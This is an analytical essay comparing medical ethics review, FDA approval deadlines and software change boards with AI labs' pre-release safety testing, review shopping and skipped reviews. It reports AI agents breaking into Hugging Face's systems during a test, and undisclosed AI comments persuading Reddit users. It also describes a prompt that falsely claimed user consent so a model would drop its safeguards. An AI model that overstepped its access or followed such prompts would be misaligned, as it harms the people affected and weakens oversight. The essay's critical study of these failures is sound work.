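Hunter calls this the most sophisticated version of the argument that ethics rules kill, but disputes it. His main point about ISIS-2 is that the eight-month delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which researchers ought to do whether or not a regulator insists, rather than from waiting in a board's queue. Whitney and Schneider accept that they cannot prove how much of the delay the consent rules caused. Some of it may still have been unnecessary, since participants in the START trial's experiment understood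 short consent forms as well as long ones, and a shorter form might have sped up recruitment. Hunter also applies the formula to the actual 77-day queue and gets 2,087 deaths, which is still alarming.

His next objection is that critics choose their cases by outcome. ISIS-2 found an unusually effective treatment for a very common illness, whereas delaying a trial that finds nothing causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider agree that trials like ISIS-2 are rare. The figure of 6,538 deaths is therefore a bad guide to the typical study, but the total across all studies could still be large. If one trial in 100 did as much good as ISIS-2 and the others did none, delaying all 100 by eight months would still cause 6,538 deaths, or about 65 per trial.

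An Australian team led by Christie estimated the deaths caused by delays in ethics review without choosing a single successful trial. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer a year, and improving survival saved roughly 360 more people each year. Ethics review of one cancer trial took about two months, a sixth of a year, so the team attributed about 60 deaths a year to the delay. This assumes that all the improvement came from research that ethics committees had held up. Whitney and Schneider themselves ask how much of it came from other causes or from research abroad.

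Hunter's last objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This is true, but a laboratory may finish as many trials a year as before and still finish each one 77 days late, which delays the results for patients they would have helped. The objection holds only if researchers can do other necessary preparation during the review. Hunter thinks they typically can. Whitney and Schneider disagree, because boards now want every detail, down to the wording of newspaper advertisements, before they approve a study.

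Critics also cite a checklist programme in Michigan, led by Peter Pronovost, that was reducing infections in intensive care when the Office for Human Research Protections halted it in 2007. They remember this case because the programme worked, and they would have little reason to cite a halted project that turned out to be useless. Unlike the boards that reviewed the ISIS-2 proposal, which had to guess at the benefits, the officials who stopped the Michigan programme could weigh the results it already had.

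Whitney later wrote a book claiming, according to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The first number is very uncertain because researchers who expect a board to object may never propose their most dangerous studies. The second depends on estimates like the ones above. Even so, the gap is so large that defenders of slow review need better evidence of its benefits than they have produced.

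### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA has deadlines for deciding on new drugs, so researchers can test what happens when reviewers run short of time. In 2008 the Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs to see which later had serious problems. The FDA found mistakes in the data, which Carpenter corrected, although he said the agency's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the corrected study still linked approval just before a deadline to later problems.

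Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later needed the FDA's most serious warning label or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more or fewer cases would noticeably change the ratio.

*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a later study with a similar result. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. In that time, 32% had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety notice from the FDA. Drugs approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The approval years overlap with Carpenter's,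 so this confirmation is only partly independent.

The study also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had safety events at 0.46 times the rate of the others. If lack of time were the whole problem, the fastest reviews should have had the worst record. A more likely explanation is that reviewers approve a drug quickly when the evidence is clear and take until the deadline when it is mixed. Drugs approved near the deadline may have more safety events because the deadline pushes reviewers to settle doubts they would otherwise have investigated, or because those drugs are more dangerous to begin with. Neither study assigned deadlines at random, so the results cannot fully separate these two explanations.

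Faster review can also be worthwhile even when it causes some harm. Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* discusses a working paper in which two University of Chicago economists valued a programme to speed up drug review. They put the benefits at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm at 55,600 lost years of life, worth $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The benefits were larger under every assumption, though the harm did not necessarily fall on the people who benefited.

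The drug studies suggest that fixed launch dates are a bigger risk for AI companies than short reviews. A short review may be enough for a model with clean results, but a fixed date is risky when results are unexplained. But the FDA reviews evidence that manufacturers have already gathered over years, whereas an AI lab's testers often have to gather and judge the evidence in the same few weeks. The lab also sets its own launch date, so it can delay a launch, but it loses sales when it does.

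### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies require an outside manager or a change advisory board to approve software changes before they go live. The DevOps Research and Assessment team, or DORA, now part of Google Cloud, studies how companies build and run software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people about their organisations. It grouped the organisations by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes caused a problem.

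DORA found that respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. Teams in that group released between once a month and once every six months, and about half of their changes failed. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failures. It found support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, which makes each release riskier. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

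The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a team that has to wait for a board will release less often, and slow releases are part of what puts a team in the lowest group. The lack of any benefit for reliability is more interesting, but it is a correlation. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post from a company that sells software for releasing changes, notes that firms sometimes create boards after a run of failures. Such a board could reduce a firm's failures and still leave its failure rate no lower than other firms'. The same post quotes an analysis of DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017 that also found no link between outside approval and failure rates, so the result has at least held up over several years.

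The respondents were not a random sample. DORA recruited them through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the survey mostly reached people who already knew DORA's recommended methods.

This research applies best to the small product changes that companies such as Meta review. Those reviews also cover thousands of changes, and a team that must wait for approval of each one may bundle them, which makes a fault harder to find. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review, automated tests to catch errors early, and more scrutiny of high-risk changes. It would reserve the board for larger decisions, such as whether an earlier launch is worth a risk to the business.

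DORA's findings carry over badly to harms that nobody notices straight away. DORA counts a change as failed when it degrades a service and someone has to repair it. A lending model that rejects too many applicants from one neighbourhood would keep running and count as a success. DORA's advice also relies on teams being able to undo a bad change, and a company cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

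### How long AI labs test their models

In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) set off a dispute about how long AI companies spend on safety tests. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for it said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, and they attributed the change to competition. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one current tester called the change "reckless" and argued that more capable models call for more caution.

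GPT-4 had six months of testing, and TechBriefly reports that testers found some of its concerning abilities only after two months. A one-week test would presumably have missed them, though better tools may since have made such abilities quicker to find.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI defended its approach by pointing to automated testing, and that Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated *Preparedness Framework*. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work was so compartmentalised that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

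Automation can make a short review long enough for some tests. A company can run thousands of known attacks on a model at once, so a week may be ample. Automation helps less with finding out what to test for, because people usually have to see one odd result before they think of the next experiment. Some thorough tests are also slow to prepare, such as training a model further on specialised data to see how much it could help a determined user with, say, a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The company replied that no standard requires such tests.

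Another dispute was over which version the testers saw. OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

More evidence was available by 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception, hidden instructions and unapproved contact between agents, along with evaluations by two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

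The clearest timetable comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside group that tested the model for biological risks. SecureBio gained access on 26 October, sent first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

| Model | Reported time | What the figure covers |
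|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 6 months | The testing period as a whole |
| o3, 2025 | Days, for some less than a week | Individual testers' access |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | 18 days from access to final report | One outside group's work on biological risks |

The three rows measure different things, so they do not show that testing time fell and then recovered. SecureBio's 18 days may also have been only a small part of the work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

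However, they were enough to change the model. SecureBio tested an early version with its separate biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. It rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models SecureBio had tested the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. The two versions shared an underlying checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards, so test results for one "nearly identical" version may not apply to another.

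SecureBio reported its first findings in only four days, but OpenAI took another week to supply the updated versions, and SecureBio took a week after that to finish checking them. A lab that allows only enough time to find a fault has to release the model either with the fault or with a repair that nobody outside has tested. The stakes were lower in this case because every version with the full production safeguards had refused the requests from the start. The repair strengthened the model's own refusals, which would matter if someone got around the filters.

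## Do teams look for the most lenient reviewer?

An OpenAI team whose model fails its release review cannot take the model to another company's reviewers. Medical researchers often have more choice, because some institutional review boards (IRBs) review studies from outside their own institution.

Suppose an IRB objects to the hospital's double-booking software. The team could send the same plan to a second board without mentioning the objection. If it expected the objection, it could choose a lenient board from the start. Or it could describe the software as an improvement to the booking service, so that the plan needs a lighter review or none. These tactics differ from launching without a required approval, which was the issue in the episode involving Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board.

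### Trying another board after a refusal

In 1998 the health department's inspector general reported hearing of "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers who were unhappy with one IRB switched to another without the second board knowing about the first. People in medical research call this IRB shopping, and the inspector general recommended requiring researchers to tell a new board about earlier reviews.

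The FDA asked for comments on a disclosure rule in *Requiring Sponsors and Investigators to Inform IRBs of Any Prior IRB Reviews* (2002). The worry was that a second board would not hear about the first board's concerns. The FDA pointed out that the inspector general had never called it wrong to seek a second opinion.

The agency asked how often shopping happened and received 55 comments. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of it and did not think it was a significant problem. The Office for Human Research Protections also had no reason to believe shopping happened regularly in the research it oversees. In its January 2006 withdrawal notice, the FDA concluded that shopping either did not occur or was too small a problem to justify a rule.

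The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A board usually cannot tell that another board has already refused a proposal, and a researcher who hid a refusal has little reason to write to the FDA about it. *Under scrutiny*, a trade report on the comments, quotes an opponent who wanted substantive evidence that existing safeguards were failing before the FDA made a new rule. But such evidence was lacking partly because nobody had to disclose earlier reviews. Helen Panageas, who worked at a New York hospital, supported disclosure and wrote that boards and researchers were "operating in a vacuum".

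In *Members of the Same Club*, an interview study of American IRBs, interviewees said that some industry-funded researchers try to "game" the system by shopping for a lenient board. Some thought this did not lower the quality of review, while others were warier. Neither these interviews nor the FDA's comments show how often it happens. A regulator could estimate the rate by matching refused proposals against later approvals for the same sponsor and product.

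AI conferences offer a rough comparison. Among ICLR papers flagged for ethical concerns, about half of those that Nishi and colleagues traced to a later version showed no visible response to the concern. Many of those researchers were probably just looking for somewhere to publish rather than a lenient reviewer, but the concern still got no visible response.

### The undercover test of 2009

To test whether a sponsor could find a lenient board, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical device company and a dangerous study. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009), the plan was to pour a litre of liquid into a woman's abdomen after surgery to help her heal. The investigators based it on a real product that had left the market after deaths and infections among patients. They also left out animal studies and gave the lead researcher a fake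 medical licence.

The investigators searched online for independent boards, which do not belong to a research institution, and picked three with light paperwork. Gregory Kutz, who led the investigation, said in O'Reilly (2009), *IRB disclosure policies, review procedures found lacking*, that the team had basically told the boards it was "shopping" for a quick turnaround.

Two boards refused the fake protocol and sent back so many questions that the investigators could not keep up the deception, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously.

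Coast was then overseeing about 300 active studies run by some 3,000 investigators, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). The FDA found that Coast had failed to determine whether the fake study minimised the risks to its subjects, or whether those risks were reasonable given the benefits. The agency had no specific knowledge that Coast's real studies lacked adequate protection. Coast agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies and soon closed.

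Erica Heath, president of Independent Review Consulting, objected that GAO had tested the industry's "low-hanging fruit" and that two of the three boards had still not approved the study. She was right that the result cannot show how many boards are lenient. But a sponsor with a bad study would also start with the least demanding boards, so GAO's selection was suitable for testing whether shopping for a lenient board could work.

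Searching for a lenient board could work even if such boards were rare. If only one board in 20 would approve a study, a sponsor who tried ten boards at random would have about a 40% chance of at least one approval. The sponsor would need fewer attempts if boards with lighter paperwork also tended to be more lenient.

The test shows what a dishonest sponsor could do but gives little evidence of what real sponsors do. The closest evidence of demand came from another part of the operation, in which GAO set up a website for a fake IRB and a real medical research company asked for its services. The company may have wanted a lenient board or just a quick one, or it may have trusted the board's registration, which the health department had granted without checking whether the information was true. The Office for Human Research Protections later added disclaimers to its website saying that registration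 does not indicate competence.

### How much boards disagree

Shopping for a lenient board helps researchers only if boards reach different decisions, and several studies have found that they do. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent an identical application to 12 UK committees whose members did not know that other committees had received it. The trial would compare stopping milk feeds with continuing them, both common practices when premature babies need a blood transfusion. Parents would receive a short information sheet, and their baby would join the trial unless they opted out.

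Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. If the researchers had applied first to one of those three and then to one of the other eleven at random, their chance of approval from the second committee would have been 9 in 11 (82%).

Real applicants would probably face fewer final refusals, because the researchers had decided beforehand to defend the opt-out system, whereas most teams would have agreed to use an ordinary consent form. A team could therefore apply to other committees to keep a design feature that the first one wanted to remove. The 12 committees came from the 27 that volunteered out of 88 invited, and volunteers may differ from the rest.

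England's Health Research Authority runs similar exercises, in which many committees review a real application that has already had a decision. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of them. The table lists their results alongside those of the other tests. Its last row comes from *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013), which tracked a study of the everyday problems hospital nurses face at work.

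| Study under review | Reviewers | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 UK committees | 9 approved, 3 refused |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 English committees | 9 asked for changes or information, 6 refused |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with a parent | 20 English committees | 15 asked for changes or information, 5 refused |
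| GAO's fake device | 3 independent American boards | 1 approved, 2 refused |
| Nurses' reports of everyday problems | 14 American hospitals | All approved, 12 after expedited review and 2 after full review |

The committees in the two English exercises could not talk to the researchers, who might have answered some of the objections. In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees raised 130 different points, but more than half of the committees agreed on only eight of them. The minutes did not make clear why some committees refused the study while others only asked for changes.

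Trace and Kolstoe note that earlier studies found committees fairly consistent in their final decisions but not in their reasons. Switching committees may therefore do little to improve a researcher's chance of approval, but may still lead to quite different conditions.

National guidance does not always remove these differences. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that Italy and Israel both had guidance covering a study of the genetics of sepsis, but only some of the centres that wanted to take part got approval.

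### Innocent reasons for choosing a board

Choosing a board in advance has become common in drug research. GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by delaying research at universities and hospitals.

Speed is one attraction of independent boards. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, compared with about 18 weeks for two boards attached to institutions. Independent boards often meet at least weekly, and many can pay their members, while other boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs.

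Sponsors also want expertise, and independent boards generally have more experience with multi-site studies. Officials at one hospital IRB told GAO that they may send later-stage drug trials to independent boards and keep their own researchers' projects in-house.

Researchers may also go to another board because they have no good way to appeal. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, a consensus conference report, says that researchers have no widely accepted way to challenge a board's refusal. Some researchers at the conference complained that boards that did not talk to them directly were unwilling to consider other views of a study's risk. If they are right, applying to a second board may be the only way to have a study reconsidered.

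However, a sponsor that chooses a board for speed may get a less demanding review without looking for one. GAO says university boards are slow partly because some try to improve a study's design instead of asking only whether it would harm the participants, so a researcher who avoids that delay also misses their suggestions.

Money is another concern, because independent boards depend on fees from the people whose work they review. In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott call this a fundamental conflict of interest. The opposing side replies that no data link a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews. Both arguments can be right, because there is no validated measure of quality. University boards also have a conflict, because their institutions want the research funding.

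### Lighter categories of review

The programme to reduce infections in Michigan's intensive care units led to a well-known dispute over how to classify it. The Johns Hopkins IRB had judged the project exempt from further review before officials halted it. The Office for Human Research Protections later said that Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full approval and patients' consent. The board had seen the project and made the classification itself, so the case shows no sign that the team was avoiding scrutiny, only that the boundary between research and improvement work is unclear.

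The 14 hospitals in the nursing study all used the same protocol and template application, yet two sent the study to a full board, so a light review category is also weak evidence of intent. Patel and colleagues also mention an incentive to seek review, since many journals will not publish data from improvement projects without IRB approval.

A partnership with a company can also change a study's review category. Cornell University did not fully review the 2014 Facebook experiment on users' emotions because the company had collected the data. Federal rules generally do not cover a company that pays for experiments on its own users. This division of work would have had the same effect whether or not anyone chose it for that reason, so the outcome is evidence of a gap in the rules. Only the partners' own discussions could show that they meant to use it.

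At Meta and Microsoft, questionnaires help decide how much scrutiny a product gets. Teams that learn which answers prompt follow-up from a human reviewer could word theirs to avoid it.

### Do release labels let AI models skip safety reports?

An AI developer can apply lighter rules to a model by changing how it describes the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming, but released it in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to the news aggregator AllSides (2025). Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro that year without the usual safety report, labeling it experimental.

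OpenAI repeated its argument when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that the company said the model introduced no new modalities, such as sound or images, and no new ways of interacting with it. AI researchers had accused OpenAI of lowering its standards of transparency.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for reporting less. If a company has already tested a more capable model, readers may learn little about the most dangerous abilities from a second full report. But a model can cause other problems without being more capable. In the same month as GPT-4.1, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT over-agreeable.

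A missing system card also doesn't prove there was no review, since OpenAI could have tested the model and kept the results private. The episode does show that OpenAI decided what counted as "frontier" and then excused its own model from the usual report. It did so openly, before California's law on frontier AI took effect. Evidence of shopping would be something like an internal message proposing the label to avoid a report.

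Labeling a release a preview does not always reduce scrutiny. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview", but its *GPT-4.5 system card* reports extensive safety evaluations before release. The GPT-5.6 preview of June 2026 went only to trusted partners so that the US government could have the model's capabilities assessed, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #77*. That preview added a check before the public release in July.

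A newer dispute is about which of its own frameworks a company reports under. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking that law at least three times. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company will assign risk tiers to new models. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and had instead assessed them under its *Preparedness Framework*.

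OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating and restricted the model as a result, so it did not choose the easier standard. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet, so OpenAI could not have assigned one. The complaint is strongest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess. The company published tests of whether Astra would attack the systems around it, but readers cannot tell which tier OpenAI thought the results deserved. The published evidence does not show whether the omission was deliberate or came from poor coordination between two documents.

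### Remedies

The inspector general's remedy, disclosure of earlier reviews, is hard to write as a rule. In its 2002 notice, the FDA asked whether a demand for major changes should count as unfavourable, and whether researchers should report approvals as well as refusals. It also worried that a second board might defensively copy a well-known institution's mistaken decision. Boards did not generally have to record their reasons for approving a study, so explaining approvals would add work. The FDA would also struggle to catch people who broke the rule, since it would not know about the first review either.

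Requiring a single board for a study at many sites removes some of the opportunity to look for a lenient reviewer, because sites can no longer get different answers to the same proposal. But the choice of board matters more, since a lenient one can approve a bad study at every site instead of only its own. The federal agency supporting the research can guard against this by looking closely at the board the researchers propose.

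In *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, workshop participants said that using a single board often creates more work for low-risk studies than separate approvals would. They wanted more exceptions, which would restore some of the choice that the single-board rule took away.

Mergers have also left sponsors with fewer independent boards to try after a refusal. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the investigational drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. But the two compete for the same customers, and several experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client.

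An appeal board would address one innocent reason for shopping, the wish for a second opinion. Its members would have read the first board's objections, which the inspector general wanted a second board to have. Exercises like the English ones could reduce the rewards of shopping by showing committees where they differ.

California's law instead holds AI developers to the rules they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that promises a report only for "frontier" models, and keeps the right to define that term, could still release another model like GPT-4.1 without a report.

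## Do systems go into use without the required review?

A team that expects trouble from reviewers can also launch its system without review. This is called shadow deployment. Engineers use the same term for silent tests on live data, which are part of the review at Duke's hospitals.

Cases of skipped review rarely become public, and the evidence for those that do varies in strength. Microsoft has admitted that it tested a model before its safety board approved it. Nobody disputes the main facts of a 2025 experiment on Reddit, though it is less clear whose rules applied. Some later claims about OpenAI rest on testimony and lawyers' arguments.

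### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, and in 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in October 2023 that they had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would go through review before its first release or before anyone built a product on it. The reviewers also tried to find out what the model could do. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

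However, in 2022 Microsoft let people in India use the unreleased GPT-4 in a test of a new version of its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. The company at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, described the episode in a letter to Sam Altman, drawing on a New York Times report.

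Microsoft's 2023 statement can still be true, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India and before the public release. In that case, a count of reviewed models would include GPT-4 without showing that the review came too late for some users.

It was already public by the time of the denial that a test had taken place in India. In February 2023 Semafor reported that Microsoft had tested its chatbot there without initially disclosing the test or what it had learned from the feedback. The denial was therefore probably about which model the company had used, or about the missing approval. Early testers had reported problems with the chatbot, which is the kind of evidence a safety board needs before a wider launch. A small trial can be a sensible part of review if the reviewers agree to it and see the results.

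There is no public evidence of what the board would have changed in India. It might have allowed the test as it was, or asked for fewer users or a clearer warning. Warren and Trahan do not explain why Microsoft did not wait. The case does show that a company could put a model into its own product without the approval of a board it had helped to create. Microsoft could not have run the test if OpenAI had withheld the model until the board approved it.

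### The Reddit experiment

In another case, which involves a university committee, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to join debates on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling anyone. This took place between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers used deltas to measure how persuasive the AI was.

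The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences had seen the plan in April 2024. It was the only one of the four studies in the application that used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers three pieces of advice, which a university spokesperson described in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

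| What the committee advised | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Justify the approach better | Argued afterwards that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules |
| Tell participants as much as possible | Told the moderators only when the experiment was over; most users learned of it from the moderators a month later |
| Follow the platform's rules in full | Posted AI comments without labelling them |

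The researchers also changed the experiment after the committee had seen it, without consulting the committee again. The forum's moderators, whose post appears in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), wrote that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values. The researchers switched to personalised arguments, using a second AI model to guess each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. Some of the resulting comments read as if they came from a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

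In its instructions to the second model, the team falsely wrote that the users had given informed consent, so the model should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The researchers probably wanted to keep the model from refusing the task, in which case they evaded the AI's safeguards as well as ignoring the committee. Their remaining check was to read every comment before posting it, and they judged none harmful.

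Whether this counts as shadow deployment depends on which review the rules required. Under the University of Zurich's policy, projects covered by Switzerland's law on human research need approval from a cantonal ethics commission. The faculty committee only makes recommendations, so the university could say that the researchers were free to reject them. But nobody reviewed the personalised version, which raised the most serious privacy problems. American rules would have been clearer, since they require researchers to get the IRB's approval before changing an approved study.

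The researchers nevertheless told the moderators that the university's board had approved the study, and quoted an approval number. They also mentioned a provision that lets researchers submit a group of studies before settling the details of each, which saves paperwork when the studies are similar. Here, it meant that a committee considered an outline, and the team could treat its opinion as covering whatever came later.

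Responsibility is even less clear. The university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, so no staff or students were involved while it ran. Yet the chair of the ethics committee told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. If the university's account is correct, this kind of review has a gap, because a researcher can leave the institution with its approval, and the committee then has little power over how they use it.

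The university at first defended the study, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that stopping publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. The committee also had no legal power to prevent publication. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had damaged the forum itself, because members can no longer trust that they are talking to people. An ethics committee that considers only the risk to each participant would miss this harm.

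Reddit then banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner expressed concern about the profiling. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Public anger therefore stopped publication, which the committee could not do, but only after the experiment was over. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to consult online communities before experiments on them.

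The committee had identified the main problems seven months before the experiment began, so earlier or more perceptive review would not have helped much. Following its advice would have changed the design. The moderators say they would have refused permission, so the researchers could not have run a secret experiment there without breaking the forum's rules.

Safer designs were available. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without involving the forum's current users. That design cannot show whether someone changes their mind after a real exchange. A compromise would be to recruit volunteers for a study of online debate and reveal the role of AI at the end. Swissinfo cites Irish researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that misinformation studies sometimes have to hide their exact purpose but say that participants must still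 know they are in a study.

### Disputed approvals at OpenAI

The joint safety board also comes up in several arguments about whether OpenAI's leaders were honest. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India.

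This account suggests that the directors, who could dismiss the chief executive, had an inaccurate picture of what the safety board had decided. Review is easier to bypass when the people who could enforce it hear about the reviewers' decisions only from the executive who wants to launch. The account does not establish that OpenAI gave customers the two unapproved enhancements.

More evidence came out in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, describes a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". According to a brief summary by AI Directory, Murati made sure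 the model went through the board anyway.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert on nonprofit boards told the court that directors could not accept such conduct, but his opinion assumed that Molo's account was correct. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, they disagree on whether the board reviewed it.

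The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened at the safety board. Murati's testimony deserves some weight because she gave it under oath and held a senior post at the time. It is evidence of an attempt to skip review rather than of a launch without it. If her account is right, the review took place because she checked what another executive had told her.

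Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for information that would resolve most of these questions: a list of every product that had bypassed its safety procedures, the circumstances in which it allowed this, and the names of the decision-makers with a veto. A company could publish such a list every year without revealing anything useful to competitors.

### Use inside the company

A developer can also use a model internally for months without breaking any review rule, because companies designed release reviews for the point when customers get access. The reviews Microsoft described in 2023 took place before a model's first release or before someone built a product on it. Use by the developer's own staff fits neither description.

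The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed how much this gap could matter. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. After further testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI ran those tests itself and had an interest in reassuring customers, but the conclusion also reflects badly on the company, because it means OpenAI was protecting outsiders better from its customers' use of its models than from its own.

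When OpenAI released Astra in September, it described new rules under which staff cannot use such a model until it has been through an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has also isolated its internal systems more strictly, encrypted checkpoints, and begun to monitor everything these models do when used internally, including their written reasoning. It then built a similar system to monitor customers' use of Astra.

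The new evaluation might not have prevented the July incident, because the agents were being tested at the time and testing a model requires running it. Stricter isolation and monitoring address that danger more directly because they work during the test. The evaluation is more useful for the next stage, when staff start giving the model ordinary work and access to the company's code.

Internal use arguably warrants a lower standard than external use, because there are fewer users, they know the model may be faulty, and the company can switch it off. Staff who use a model every day may also notice faults that the formal tests missed. But a model used inside the company may be able to reach the code and training systems behind future models, which no customer's copy can. OpenAI acknowledges that unauthorised actions by a model are a risk during development as well as after release.

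A rule for internal use also gives teams a new way to seek a more lenient review. A research team in a hurry could describe its work as testing or training, which may not need the same approval. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define internal use precisely and record who runs each model and why. In its overview of the Astra release, OpenAI does not state what standard a model must meet or who can make an exception.

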